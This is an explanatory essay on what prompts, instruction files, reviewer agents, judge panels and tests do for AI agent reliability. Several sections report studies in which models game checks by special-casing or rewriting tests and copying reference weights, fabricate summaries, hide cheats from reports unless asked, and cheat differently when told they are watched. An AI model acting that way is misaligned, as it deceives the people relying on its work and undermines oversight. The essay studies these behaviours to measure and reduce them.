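Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. Suppose that a network trains on sequences from many sources, and that nothing in the data names the source. To predict the next item, the network has to infer the source from what it has read so far. The best possible predictor gives each task a probability and averages over all of them:

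P(next item | text so far) = Σ P(next item | text so far, task) × P(task | text so far)

Training that keeps reducing prediction errors pushes a flexible enough network towards this predictor. The weights then determine which tasks the network considers and how probable each one is before it reads the prompt. A prompt can shift these probabilities but can't add a task to the ones the network considers.

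The team tested the idea on small networks that had learned to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. For such coins, the ideal estimate of the chance of heads after *n* flips with *h* heads is (*h*+1)/(*n*+2), so it starts at 50%. Suppose the network should predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of 10 flips with 2 heads moves the prediction to 3/12, or 25%. A prompt of 100 flips with 20 heads moves it to 21/102, or 20.6%. In general, a long enough prompt can bring the predictor arbitrarily close to the ideal for any single task that had some probability in training.

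### When the weights have to change

Prompts can fail when the target is a mixture of tasks. Suppose every sequence comes from one of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and one with an 80% chance. After seven heads and three tails, an ideal predictor assigns almost all probability to the 80% coin, so it predicts heads with a probability of about 80%. The trained network still gives weight to all the biases in between, so it predicts 8/12, or 67%. A prompt of mostly tails would shift its predictions towards the 20% coin and away from the 80% coin, and an even mix would shift them towards a fair coin. Genewein and colleagues found no prompt that solved this problem, but training the weights further solved it.

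Prompts also fail when the target requires behaviour unlike anything the network learned, because the prompt has no suitable behaviour to select. The team cites earlier experiments in which optimised prompts brought out skills a model already had but could not teach it new ones.

The team also got a result that goes beyond the theory by trying soft prompts, which are strings of numbers fed directly into the network in place of words or coin flips. A soft prompt six items long worked better than any sequence of six flips, and soft prompts even made untrained networks predict fairly well. But soft prompts still could not solve the two-coin problem, and a user who writes instructions in ordinary words cannot use them.

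### From coin flips to agents

The theory assumes that the network is flexible enough, that training has run to completion, and that the input resembles the training data. None of this is certain for a large language model. No one has a list of the tasks such a model learned, so it is hard to know in advance whether a request is new to it. Even if an ideal prompt exists, a developer may not find it.

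The theory is still useful for thinking about learned tendencies. If a model's weights support both thorough and superficial work, a prompt can make thorough work more likely, and under the theory this effect could be very large. The claim that prompts never remove a learned tendency therefore needs experimental evidence.

The theory also suggests that a good instruction may lose its effect because everything the agent reads later is evidence too. After an hour of failing tests, the text in the context window may resemble situations in which the model learned to cut corners, even though the instruction is still there.

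### Fifty chances to take a shortcut

If a prompt works like evidence, it multiplies the odds of one behaviour against another. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut at 20% of its opportunities, which is odds of 1 to 4. An instruction that cuts the odds tenfold brings them to 1 to 40, or a probability of about 2.4%. If a long task offers 50 independent opportunities, the chance of at least one shortcut is

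1 − (40/41)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.71

The average number of shortcuts falls from 10 per task to 1.2, which any user would notice. But about seven tasks in ten still contain at least one. To get that down to one task in twenty, the instruction would have to cut the odds about 240-fold.

Real opportunities to take a shortcut are not independent. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of text games in which they could cheat. Three of the five models cheated, often only after several games, and a model that had cheated once was much more likely to cheat again. The effect on the 71% depends on what the 2.4% measures. If it is the risk at each opportunity before the first shortcut, the 71% is still correct, but the affected tasks contain more shortcuts than the calculation implies. If it is an average over all opportunities, the shortcuts are concentrated in fewer tasks, and the true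 figure is below 71%.

### Telling models not to cheat

In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in nearly every run of one of its tests. The task was to speed up a program that trains a model while keeping the trained weights almost the same. The shortcut is to copy the reference weights instead of training the model. METR tried several changes to the prompt, but none really helped, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a small replication on LessWrong.

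o3 cheated in all ten baseline runs of the replication. Neither a ban on copying the reference model nor a longer, clearer version of the prompt made a difference. The author then noticed that o3 sometimes treated the task as a competition, and added a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification. Cheating fell to three runs in ten. With so few runs, the true rate under the warning could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but the contrast with the plain ban is striking. Cheating returned in a version written as a casual request from a colleague, but that version contained neither the ban nor the warning, so the result doesn't show whether a realistic tone helps.

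Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, counted cheating without having to judge each case. They took existing coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written description, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Some models rewrote the tests. Others used special-casing, which means writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer.

On short programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt. The strictest prompt, which told the model to stop and explain any flawed test and not to adapt its code to pass, cut that rate to 1%. The same prompt cut o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On larger repairs that spanned several files, strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Zhong and colleagues used a different scaffold for each kind of task,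 so the harder tasks may not be the only reason the prompt helped less there.

Giving a model an acceptable way to stop often worked better than a stricter ban on cheating. When the team let models end the larger repairs by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) extended such tests to eight settings, five of them outside coding. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but the file for one article was empty, and the model knew that the check looked only at the answer's format. When models were allowed to skip tasks they couldn't do, nearly all of them invented a summary less than 3% of the time. In another setting, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by logging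 an invalid sale, and explicitly banning this brought the rate close to zero. Both remedies were less effective in coding. The researchers also point out that their bans named the exact exploit each setting offered. A developer who doesn't know how an agent will cheat can't write a ban that specific, so the benefit in ordinary use is probably smaller.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit for prompts used during training. Prompts that prohibited cheating delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it.

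### What a single sentence did in 2026

Newer models respond to wording too. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 60 of the short impossible problems, each with one wrong test. The model cheated on 22 of them, always by special-casing. Ghosh then added one sentence to the prompt and ran the same tasks again:

| Added sentence | Cheats in 60 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript and check for cheating | 8 |
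| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

On the original, solvable versions, the model still succeeded honestly 28 or 29 times out of 30. A plain rule that didn't mention an observer worked best, which suggests that the effect doesn't come only from expecting to be caught. But the rule also named the shortcut the model favoured, and Ghosh says the data can't separate the effect of being reminded of the rule from that of expecting detection.

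A model given such a notice may still cheat where it thinks nobody is looking. Ghosh tested this by giving the model a second command tool and falsely telling it that the tool was unrecorded. The model cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, but never through the second tool.

The timing of the instruction also matters. In 16 of the 55 cheats in Ghosh's first study, the model wrote the special case into its first version of the code, before running any tests. A reminder that appears only after repeated failures would come too late to prevent those cheats.

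Ghosh also asked each model for a final report, and the models admitted all 55 cheats. Without that request, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had not mentioned the special case in any of their 52 cheats. This fits Greenblatt's experience that models usually admit a problem when asked. The request invited disclosure by asking for anything the user should know, but it is an easy remedy for this kind of omission.

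Even with the best of these sentences, the agent still cheated on one task in 60. At that rate, an agent given 50 such tasks would have about a 57% chance of cheating at least once. With only 60 tasks in the test, the true rate could be as high as 9%.

Other wording can make agents cheat more. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), every agent's instructions forbade cheating on the tests, and agents broke the rule in 4 of 68 cases. When one more sentence explained that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, they broke it in 30 of 68. The sentence was true and gave no permission to cheat, and a developer might easily include it as background. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule throughout Vaid's experiments, even when it could see that a teammate's cheat had passed.

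A prohibition can also backfire. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports hacking rates on impossible computer-use tasks with and without an instruction not to hack. With the instruction, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. An instruction that works on one model is therefore worth trying on another, but only a new test can show whether it works.

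### Standing instructions for coding agents

Many software teams keep instructions in a file, often named AGENTS.md, that the scaffold loads at the start of every task. These files typically describe the project's layout, tools and conventions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they help. Four coding agents attempted 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had written their own file. The agents worked with no file, a model-generated file or, on the smaller projects, the developers' file.

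Compared with having no file, generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the well-known projects and 2 points on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. But generated files raised the cost by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

The files did change what the agents did. Agents used the package tool uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which accounts for much of the extra cost. But descriptions of the project did not help them find the relevant code sooner, probably because they could find it by searching. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only what the agent can't learn from the project itself, such as unusual conventions.

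The study measured whether the finished code passed its tests, so it can't show whether a file stops an agent from breaking a rule that no test covers. A file that forbids changes to payment records could be worth including even if the success rate stays the same. The study also covered only projects in Python, a language the models handle well.

### As instructions multiply

A team that adds a rule after every mistake will soon have a long list, and the agent is more likely to break at least one rule as the list grows, just as it is more likely to make an error in a task with more steps. An agent that followed each rule 98% of the time, independently, would follow all of 50 rules in only 36% of tasks. A new rule may still prevent the mistake it targets, but it also makes the agent less likely to follow every rule.

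The direct evidence on length is mixed. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant link between a file's length and success, although the developers' files ranged from 24 to about 2,000 words. But Greenblatt got worse results from Opus 4.6 with a very thorough checklist.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search for harmless-looking additions to a prompt that would make a model fail. When trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins was added to a prompt for competition mathematics, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The model could still do the mathematics, but it ended most responses with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of its answer. Because the search was looking for the worst wording, the result is weak evidence about typical prompts, but it shows that two pieces of text can interact in ways nobody would predict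 from reading them.

### Rewriting prompts from failures

The strongest case for prompts comes from software that writes them. GEPA, the system that Agrawal and colleagues built, treats a prompt as something to improve by trial and error, while the weights stay fixed. It needs a set of practice tasks and a scoring function that also returns comments, such as an error message or a list of missed requirements. It then works as follows:

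1. It sets aside some of the tasks for comparing prompts and scores the starting prompt on them.
2. It picks a prompt to improve, choosing at random among those that hold the best score on at least one task. Prompts that lead on more tasks have a better chance.
3. It runs that prompt on a small batch of other practice tasks and records the model's reasoning, tool calls, results, scores and comments.
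4. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the instructions for one part of the system.
5. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch. If the score improves, the prompt joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the comparison tasks.
6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score.

The second step keeps the search from getting stuck. Across four tasks, always improving the current best prompt gained an average of 6 points, while GEPA's method gained 12.

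One of the test systems answered questions by searching for documents twice. The original prompt for the second search was a one-line instruction to write a query. GEPA wrote a new prompt explaining that the first search usually finds only part of the answer and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first result gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the whole region, the model should search for the region.

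Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on the small open model Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 attempts at each kind of task, and GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100.

| Test | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
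| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA had an advantage because it learned from written comments, while GRPO learned only from scores. A comment that explains a mistake carries more information than a score, which is part of the reason GEPA needed so few attempts. The largest gains came where the original prompt had left out what the system was for, so much of the improvement probably came from adding missing information. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, where a missing explanation of the task is less likely to be the problem.

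The comparison does not show that prompts beat training in general. The model was small, and GRPO made it slightly worse at following instructions, which suggests that this training was far from the best possible. The tests also did not measure whether a model skips work or overclaims. GEPA depends on its scoring function just as training does, so a weak grader would push both in the wrong direction.

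### Error messages that agents ignored

GEPA finishes rewriting the prompt before anyone uses the agent, while SCOPE, a system by Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), rewrites it during the task. The team first examined 1.5 million lines of logs from agents that did research on the web. In more than 70 cases, an agent misused a tool, got an error message listing the valid options, acknowledged the error, and then repeated the same action. Some agents made up data to get past an error, for instance by assuming what a file contained. Others never hit an error but kept searching for a single phrase when a synonym would have found more.

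In these failures, the correct option was in the context window but the agent didn't act on it, so missing information doesn't fully explain them. SCOPE turns the message into an instruction. After an error or a finished subtask, a model generates two guidelines from the log, and another model call selects the better one. SCOPE adds that guideline to the agent's own prompt for the current task, and keeps it for later tasks if it seems general enough. When there are more than ten lasting guidelines in one area, SCOPE merges them, because Pei and colleagues expect a long list to dilute the agent's attention.

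SCOPE raised the share of tasks solved on GAIA, the general-assistant test that Rabanser and colleagues also used, from 32.7% to 57.0%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the share rose from 14.2% to 38.6%. But nearly half of the gain on GAIA, 10.9 points, came from running two versions of the agent, one with guidelines for efficiency and one with guidelines for thoroughness, and counting a task as solved if either succeeded. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which version got it right. Without this step, SCOPE solved 46.1% of the tasks, a gain of 13.3 points. Merging the guidelines contributed only 1.8 points, or three tasks out of 165, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether long lists do harm.

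All the scores also come from two runs per task, with a task counted as solved if either run succeeded. They show that better instructions make agents more capable, but not that an agent will succeed every time.

### New models and new tasks

An optimised prompt is more useful if it still works on a different model. Agrawal and colleagues used prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, unchanged, on GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from another company. The average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts that GEPA wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini. Half of the reused prompts' total gain across the tests came from HotpotQA, which improved by 27.7 points, while the two mathematics tests improved by 3.3 and 1.1. This again fits the idea that the prompts mainly carried information about the task, which is as useful to one model as to another.

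The 2026 results on AGENTS.md files are less encouraging. When Gloaguen and colleagues gave two weaker models files written by stronger models, success rose by 2% on the well-known projects and fell by 3% on the smaller ones. Changing the instructions used to generate the files made no consistent difference either.

There is less evidence that prompt improvements carry over to new tasks. GEPA's transfer test changed the model but kept the same six kinds of task. SCOPE carries some guidelines from one task to the next, and the step that separates these from temporary guidelines added 3.6 points on GAIA. That is six more tasks solved out of 165, all from the same benchmark.

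## When a reviewer agent helps and when it hurts

Developers add a reviewer to catch failures that a prompt doesn't prevent. To improve the result, the reviewer has to detect a failure, explain it, and get the agent to fix it. A reviewer can do one of these well and another badly, and its interruptions can also ruin work that was going well.

### Detection, diagnosis and repair

According to *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), models at the time couldn't find the mistakes in a piece of reasoning but could correct a mistake if told where it was.

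Failures on long tasks are difficult to diagnose because a run can contain hundreds of steps, and a single early decision may have caused the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that model judges can be unreliable at finding that decision in long runs.

The information an agent receives with a warning can matter more than the warning's timing. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) discusses Outcome Monitors, a system that warns an agent about a fault in its workflow and gives it information that helps it recover. Agents completed more tasks with this system. Its developers then issued the same number of warnings at other points in the runs, and the original timing was better by only 0.9 points (95% confidence interval −4.4 to +6.1). The detectable gain therefore came from the recovery information, although the test can't rule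 out that good timing is worth several points.

### What an interruption is worth

Consider a reviewer that watches an agent work and can interrupt it. Without the reviewer, a share *f* of runs would fail. The reviewer detects such a failure with probability *d*, and its interruption then rescues the run with probability *r*. In a run that would have succeeded, the reviewer raises a false alarm with probability *a*, and the interruption then spoils the run with probability *b*. The reviewer changes the success rate by

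*f·d·r* − (1−*f*)·*a·b*

The same reviewer can help on hard tasks and hurt on easy ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, let *d* = 0.9, *r* = 0.2, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.5. If 20% of runs would fail without the reviewer, it rescues 3.6% of all runs and spoils 4.0%, a net loss of 0.4 percentage points. If 60% would fail, it rescues 10.8% and spoils 2.0%, a net gain of 8.8 points. The reviewer breaks even at a failure rate of about 22%.

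Better detection isn't necessarily the best way to improve this reviewer. At a failure rate of 20%, single changes to the example have these effects:

| Change | Net effect in points |
|---|---|
| None | −0.4 |
| Perfect detection (*d* = 1) | 0.0 |
| Half as many false alarms (*a* = 0.05) | +1.6 |
| Twice as many rescues (*r* = 0.4) | +3.2 |

Perfect detection only gets the reviewer to break-even, because four in five of the failing runs it interrupts still fail.

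False alarms are a particular danger on long tasks, because a reviewer that judges every step has many chances to raise one. If it wrongly objects to 2% of steps, with each error independent of the others, it raises at least one false alarm in about 45% of successful 30-step runs. With *a* at 0.45 and the other numbers as before, the reviewer would lower the success rate by almost 15 points at a failure rate of 20%.

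### An accurate reviewer that lowered success rates

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an accurate reviewer interrupts real agents. They trained a small model (0.6 billion parameters) as the reviewer, using 7,636 steps from agents' runs, each labeled by whether its run eventually succeeded. On tasks it had not seen, the reviewer had an AUROC of 0.94. This means that when it compared a step from a failed run with one from a successful run, it rated the step from the failed run as riskier about 94% of the time.

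The reviewer intervened when it put the chance of failure above 60%, up to three times per run. The team tested two interventions. A rollback undid the agent's latest action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. A warning let the action stand but told the agent that the action might lead to failure and asked it to reconsider. The team tested each intervention with the reviewer's raw confidence and with a version corrected for overconfidence.

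The agents ran on three models and attempted 100 questions from HotPotQA, 30 tasks from GAIA and 202 simulated household tasks from the ALFWorld benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | Success without reviewer (%) | Success with reviewer, worst to best variant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7 to 54.7 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7 to 70.3 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7 to 38.5 |
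| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 8.9 to 14.5 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 to 31.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 12.2 to 16.7 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9 to 8.6 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 13.4 to 15.8 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.3 to 16.6 |

No variant raised success on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax lost at least 25 points on both. The GAIA losses for the other two models are too small to distinguish from noise with only 30 tasks. On ALFWorld, where agents nearly always failed, warnings raised Qwen's success rate by 2.8 points (*p* = 0.014). Vasudev and colleagues treat this as evidence of the effect's direction rather than its exact size.

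Nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. For example, when asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, the Qwen agent without the reviewer immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo". With the reviewer, it reconsidered after three interruptions and finally answered in Chinese characters, which counted as wrong. The share of MiniMax's HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1% with the reviewer, because repeated rollbacks used up its steps.

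This pattern limits how far the result applies to long tasks. Many HotPotQA questions have a short answer that the model already knows, so interrupting it early can spoil many correct answers but improve few wrong ones. Repairing software, by contrast, usually takes an agent more than two steps.

The team then looked for a better way to use the reviewer. On HotPotQA with Qwen, the best of six confidence thresholds still left the agent 3 points below its success rate without a reviewer. Interrupting at random, about as often as the reviewer did, gave a 49% success rate, compared with 51% for the reviewer. Larger reviewers, with 14 billion parameters, predicted failure no better. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation tailored to the situation raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without a reviewer. The same change lowered MiniMax's success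 rate from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Even a perfect detector would have helped only modestly. If the reviewer had used rollback only on runs that would otherwise fail, success on HotPotQA would have risen by 4.0 to 7.7 points, which implies that rollback rescued only 11% to 18% of failing runs. Running the agent twice and always choosing the better result would have added 6.7 to 11.0 points, which implies that a fresh attempt succeeded on 23% to 31% of the tasks that had failed. Starting a failing run again was therefore more likely to succeed than continuing it after a rollback. A real user would gain less from the second attempt, because they can't always tell which result is better.

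### Trying the reviewer on fifty tasks

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot before anyone switches on such a reviewer. The developer runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without it, and counts the share of failing runs that it rescues and the share of successful runs that it spoils. In the formula above, these are *d·r* and *a·b*. The reviewer is worth using only if

*f* > *a·b* / (*d·r* + *a·b*)

In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen failed 89% of the time without the reviewer. The reviewer turned about 12% of the failing runs into successes and about 56% of the successful runs into failures. It should therefore help only when the failure rate is above 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. Qwen's failure rate was higher, so the team predicted a gain. In the full test, the success rate rose by 1.1 to 2.8 percentage points.

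Within a single pilot, this rule is the same as checking whether the success rate went up. Measuring the two shares separately is still useful because it shows whether the reviewer rescues too few failures or spoils too many successes, and helps roughly forecast results on easier or harder tasks. But the estimates can be very noisy. With a success rate of 11%, only five or six runs in a round of 50 succeed, so the estimate of how often the reviewer spoils a success depends on those few runs. A pilot of this size can reveal a loss of 25 points, but it can't reliably distinguish a gain of 3 points from no effect.

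### Mistakes that agents repair themselves

A reviewer can be right that the agent has made a mistake and still be wrong to interrupt, because the agent may fix the mistake itself. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop software. The agents repaired 725 of them, or 52%, without outside help. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the problem at the next step and soon returned to the airline's page.

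The formula counts an interruption as a false alarm if the agent would have repaired the error and finished the task anyway. A reviewer that objected to every error in this collection would interrupt the agent needlessly about half the time. Agents repaired 55% of their errors in the main set of desktop and browser tasks, but only 33% in a separate set of web tasks that used a different model and scaffold.

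Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict which errors an agent will repair on its own, so that a reviewer can leave those alone. This should reduce needless interruptions, but the reviewer still needs a way to rescue runs in which the agent won't repair its errors.

### Advice when the agent hesitates

A different design produced a much larger gain on ALFWorld. In *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026), the agent chooses each action from a list of those the simulation allows. The scaffold calculates the model's uncertainty from the probabilities the model gives those actions. If the probability is spread over many actions, or the top two are nearly tied, the scaffold calls a reviewer, which is the same model with a different prompt. The agent then takes the action the reviewer recommends. For example, in an online shopping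 task with a $20 limit, the agent was inclined to buy a red T-shirt for $25, and the reviewer chose one for $18.

The full system raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 24.6% to 78.3%, but it also trained the model on its own successful runs. Without that training, success still reached 72.3%, with an average of three reviewer calls per task. By the formula, the reviewer must have rescued at least 63% of the runs that would have failed.

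The different kinds of help probably explain much of the contrast with Vasudev and colleagues' results, although the models and scaffolds also differed. From their standard warning, the agent learned only that something might be wrong, while Park and colleagues' reviewer supplied the next action. Calling this reviewer at every step also raised success well above the agent's unaided rate, to 62.0% in one comparison and 74.8% in another, but used about five times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. Most of the gain therefore came from the advice itself, and calling the reviewer selectively mainly reduced token use. With the largest model on a simulated navigation game, constant review did slightly better than selective review, at 86.2% against 82.8%.

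The scaffold needs access to the model's probabilities and a list of permitted actions, which an agent that writes code or a research report does not have. It can also miss an error if the agent is confident in it. In a check on the navigation game, the agent disagreed with a reference program in 20 of the 44 decisions where it was most undecided, but also in 8 of the 45 where it was least undecided. An agent that habitually declares unfinished work complete may do so without hesitation, and the scaffold would then never call the reviewer.

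### When reviewers miss the same things

Adding a second reviewer helps less if it misses the same failures as the first. If two reviewers each miss 20% of failures and their misses are independent, only 4% of failures (0.2 × 0.2) get past both.

Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses are common to both, perhaps because neither recognises a certain type of bug. These shared misses make up 10% of all failures. Among the remaining 90%, each reviewer independently misses one in nine, so both miss another 1.1% of all failures by coincidence. In total, both miss about 11% of failures, nearly three times as many as independent reviewers would. The correlation between their misses is about 0.44.

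Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the one with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A reviewer model that judges an answer by comparing it with its own will approve a mistake that it shares.

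Newer models still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Across six leading models, those from different companies shared about as many errors as those from the same company, so choosing a reviewer from another company may add little independence.

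A common formula converts the average correlation *ρ* among *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

*n* / (1 + (*n*−1)·*ρ*)

This number can't exceed 1/*ρ*, however many judges a developer adds. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. By the formula, they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people rejected.

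Panels can still be worthwhile. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), many of them the same models with different prompts, were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every one of its members. Changing the model family added more independent evidence than changing the prompt.

Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with smaller open models, with a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones roughly doubled the equivalent number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were wrong more often. The mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a harder set of safety questions, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

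More votes can also make a wrong answer more likely to pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined eight model judges that accepted or rejected answers to mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Moving from one vote to a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The extra votes made almost no difference to the final results. On a set of difficult science questions, where fewer wrong answers passed most of the judges, the extra votes improved the final results by as much as 4.8 points.

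All of these studies used short questions or pairs of responses. Reviewers of an agent's long report might share even more errors, because they all read the same account of the work. Some of the accounts that fooled Greenblatt's reviewers were misleading, and adding reviewers who rely on a misleading account won't help much.

### Asking a model to check itself

When a model reviews its own work, the review may share the work's errors because the same weights produce both. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, concluded that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. They recommended giving models such feedback where it exists, for example by running a model's code and showing it the results.

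This finding doesn't describe all language models, though people still cite it as if it did. Reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer, learned in training to check and revise their work as they go, so prompting them to check again may only make them repeat what they have already done. This fits the results in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of self-correction methods. The methods improved accuracy overall, particularly on complex reasoning, but reasoning models gained little from them and took much longer.

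Gains may also be small because the model's first attempts were better to begin with. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. It proposes that a strong model has already avoided the easy mistakes, so those that remain are harder for it to fix.

Unlike the models that Huang and colleagues tested, agents also see error messages, web pages and test results as they work, so many of their corrections draw on outside feedback. The 725 repaired errors in Duan and colleagues' collection therefore show that agents can recover without a reviewer, but they don't show that a model can find its mistakes by thinking alone.

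### What a test adds to a second opinion

A test can provide information that neither the agent nor a reviewer has. When it runs the agent's code, the result depends on what the code does rather than on how convincingly the agent describes it. The same is true of a database lookup or a simulation that checks a design. Tests also miss cases that their author left out, but these need not be the cases a model would miss. That advantage shrinks if the agent writes tests for its own code, because it may overlook the same case in both.

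Developers often have an agent retry a task until an attempt passes the tests, and the scaffold then submits that attempt. If the tests were perfect, the agent would eventually solve any task it has some chance of solving. But when tests are imperfect, a wrong attempt may pass before a correct one does.

Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability *p*, and that the checker accepts correct attempts with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *w*. However many attempts the agent makes, its chance of submitting a correct one can't exceed

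*p·t* / (*p·t* + (1−*p*)·*w*)

If a checker accepts every correct attempt and one in ten wrong ones, and the agent is right 30% of the time, the limit is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.07), or 81%. Iyengar's exact formula for a fixed number of attempts gives 73% for five attempts. Twenty attempts come within a tenth of a point of the limit, so more would barely help.

The limit is much lower on hard tasks. If the agent is right only 5% of the time, at most 34% of the attempts that pass the same checker are correct. Reaching 90% would require a checker that accepts only about one in 170 wrong attempts. Repeated attempts therefore need the most accurate checkers on the tasks where agents fail most often.

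Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this cap on short programming problems. They accepted solutions that passed a benchmark's original tests, then ran more thorough tests to see which were correct. Some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their accepted solutions were wrong.

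Stroebl and colleagues also considered cases where a wrong solution does harm, as a hidden bug in a product would. Later attempts are then riskier, because the problems still unsolved tend to be the hard ones, where a solution that passes the check is more likely to be wrong. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing power was free, and could be zero for a weak model when mistakes did serious harm.

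Good tests are still necessary with stronger models. Iyengar measured how often a model's wrong solutions pass the original tests, and the rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that a larger share of the passing solutions from weaker models were wrong. At Iyengar's rates, if the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, about 12% of the weak model's passing solutions are wrong, compared with about 5% of the strong model's. Because the old tests catch a smaller share of the strong model's errors, a developer who switches to a better model needs to measure again how often the checker passes wrong solutions.

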